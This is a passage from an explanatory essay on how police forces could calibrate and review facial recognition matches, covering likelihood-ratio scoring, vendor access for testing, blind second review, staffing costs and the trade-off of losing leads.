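A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 scores 1, and lower scores are better. Confident mistakes raise the score more: reporting a ratio of 1,000 for two strangers adds a penalty of about 10 for that pair, compared with 1.6 for a ratio of 2. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) cites work that cut the score from about 1 to 0.15 for glass fragments, and from 0.189 to 0.163 for voice recordings. A police force would need the equivalent figure for faces, measured on images like its own.

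None of this requires the vendor's source code, but the vendor would have to supply full scores rather than just a ranked list, let the force or a laboratory run the exact version in bulk and publish the results, and give notice of updates, since a new version needs new calibration. The photographs could come from solved cases. About 4,500 people are enough to make 10 million non-mated pairs, though it would be much harder to find 4,500 who appear in both a mugshot and a poor surveillance image.

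A likelihood ratio could influence a reviewer as much as a raw score does, so the investigator should receive it only after the reviewer has finished. The investigator should not multiply that ratio by a second one for the reviewer's opinion as though the two were independent, because the same resemblance may have produced both.

### Time, staff and lost leads

Police in Britain run roughly 25,000 searches of their national database each month. If a second reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take nearly 4,200 hours a month, or about 30 full-time staff. Full forensic comparison is not feasible at that scale. Even at one day per search, it would require about 1,250 examiners, and Phillips, Yates and colleagues say such comparisons typically take days or weeks.

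Police forces could review matches more carefully if they reserved the extra work for the few searches that matter most. One trained reviewer might be enough when an investigator only wants to check phone records, while a second, blind review could be added before police show the photograph to a witness or apply for a warrant. If a child is missing, police may be justified in acting on the first review and completing the second afterwards.

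Stricter review also misses some offenders. The untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 67 per cent of mated pairs. If two such reviewers worked independently and both had to accept a pair, only 45 per cent would be accepted. Police could fairly object to losing leads, but averaging the two reviewers' ratings or sending disagreements to an examiner would address this better than abandoning the second review.

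Hiding a suspect's record and saving the reviewer's first answer are easy once the software supports them. Separating the reviewer from the investigator is harder in a small department, where one officer may do both jobs. Small departments could share a regional unit, but warnings can get lost between agencies, as Robert Dillon's lawyers believe happened in Florida. The unit's report would have to include the probe image and any doubts about its quality, and it would have to reach the judge.
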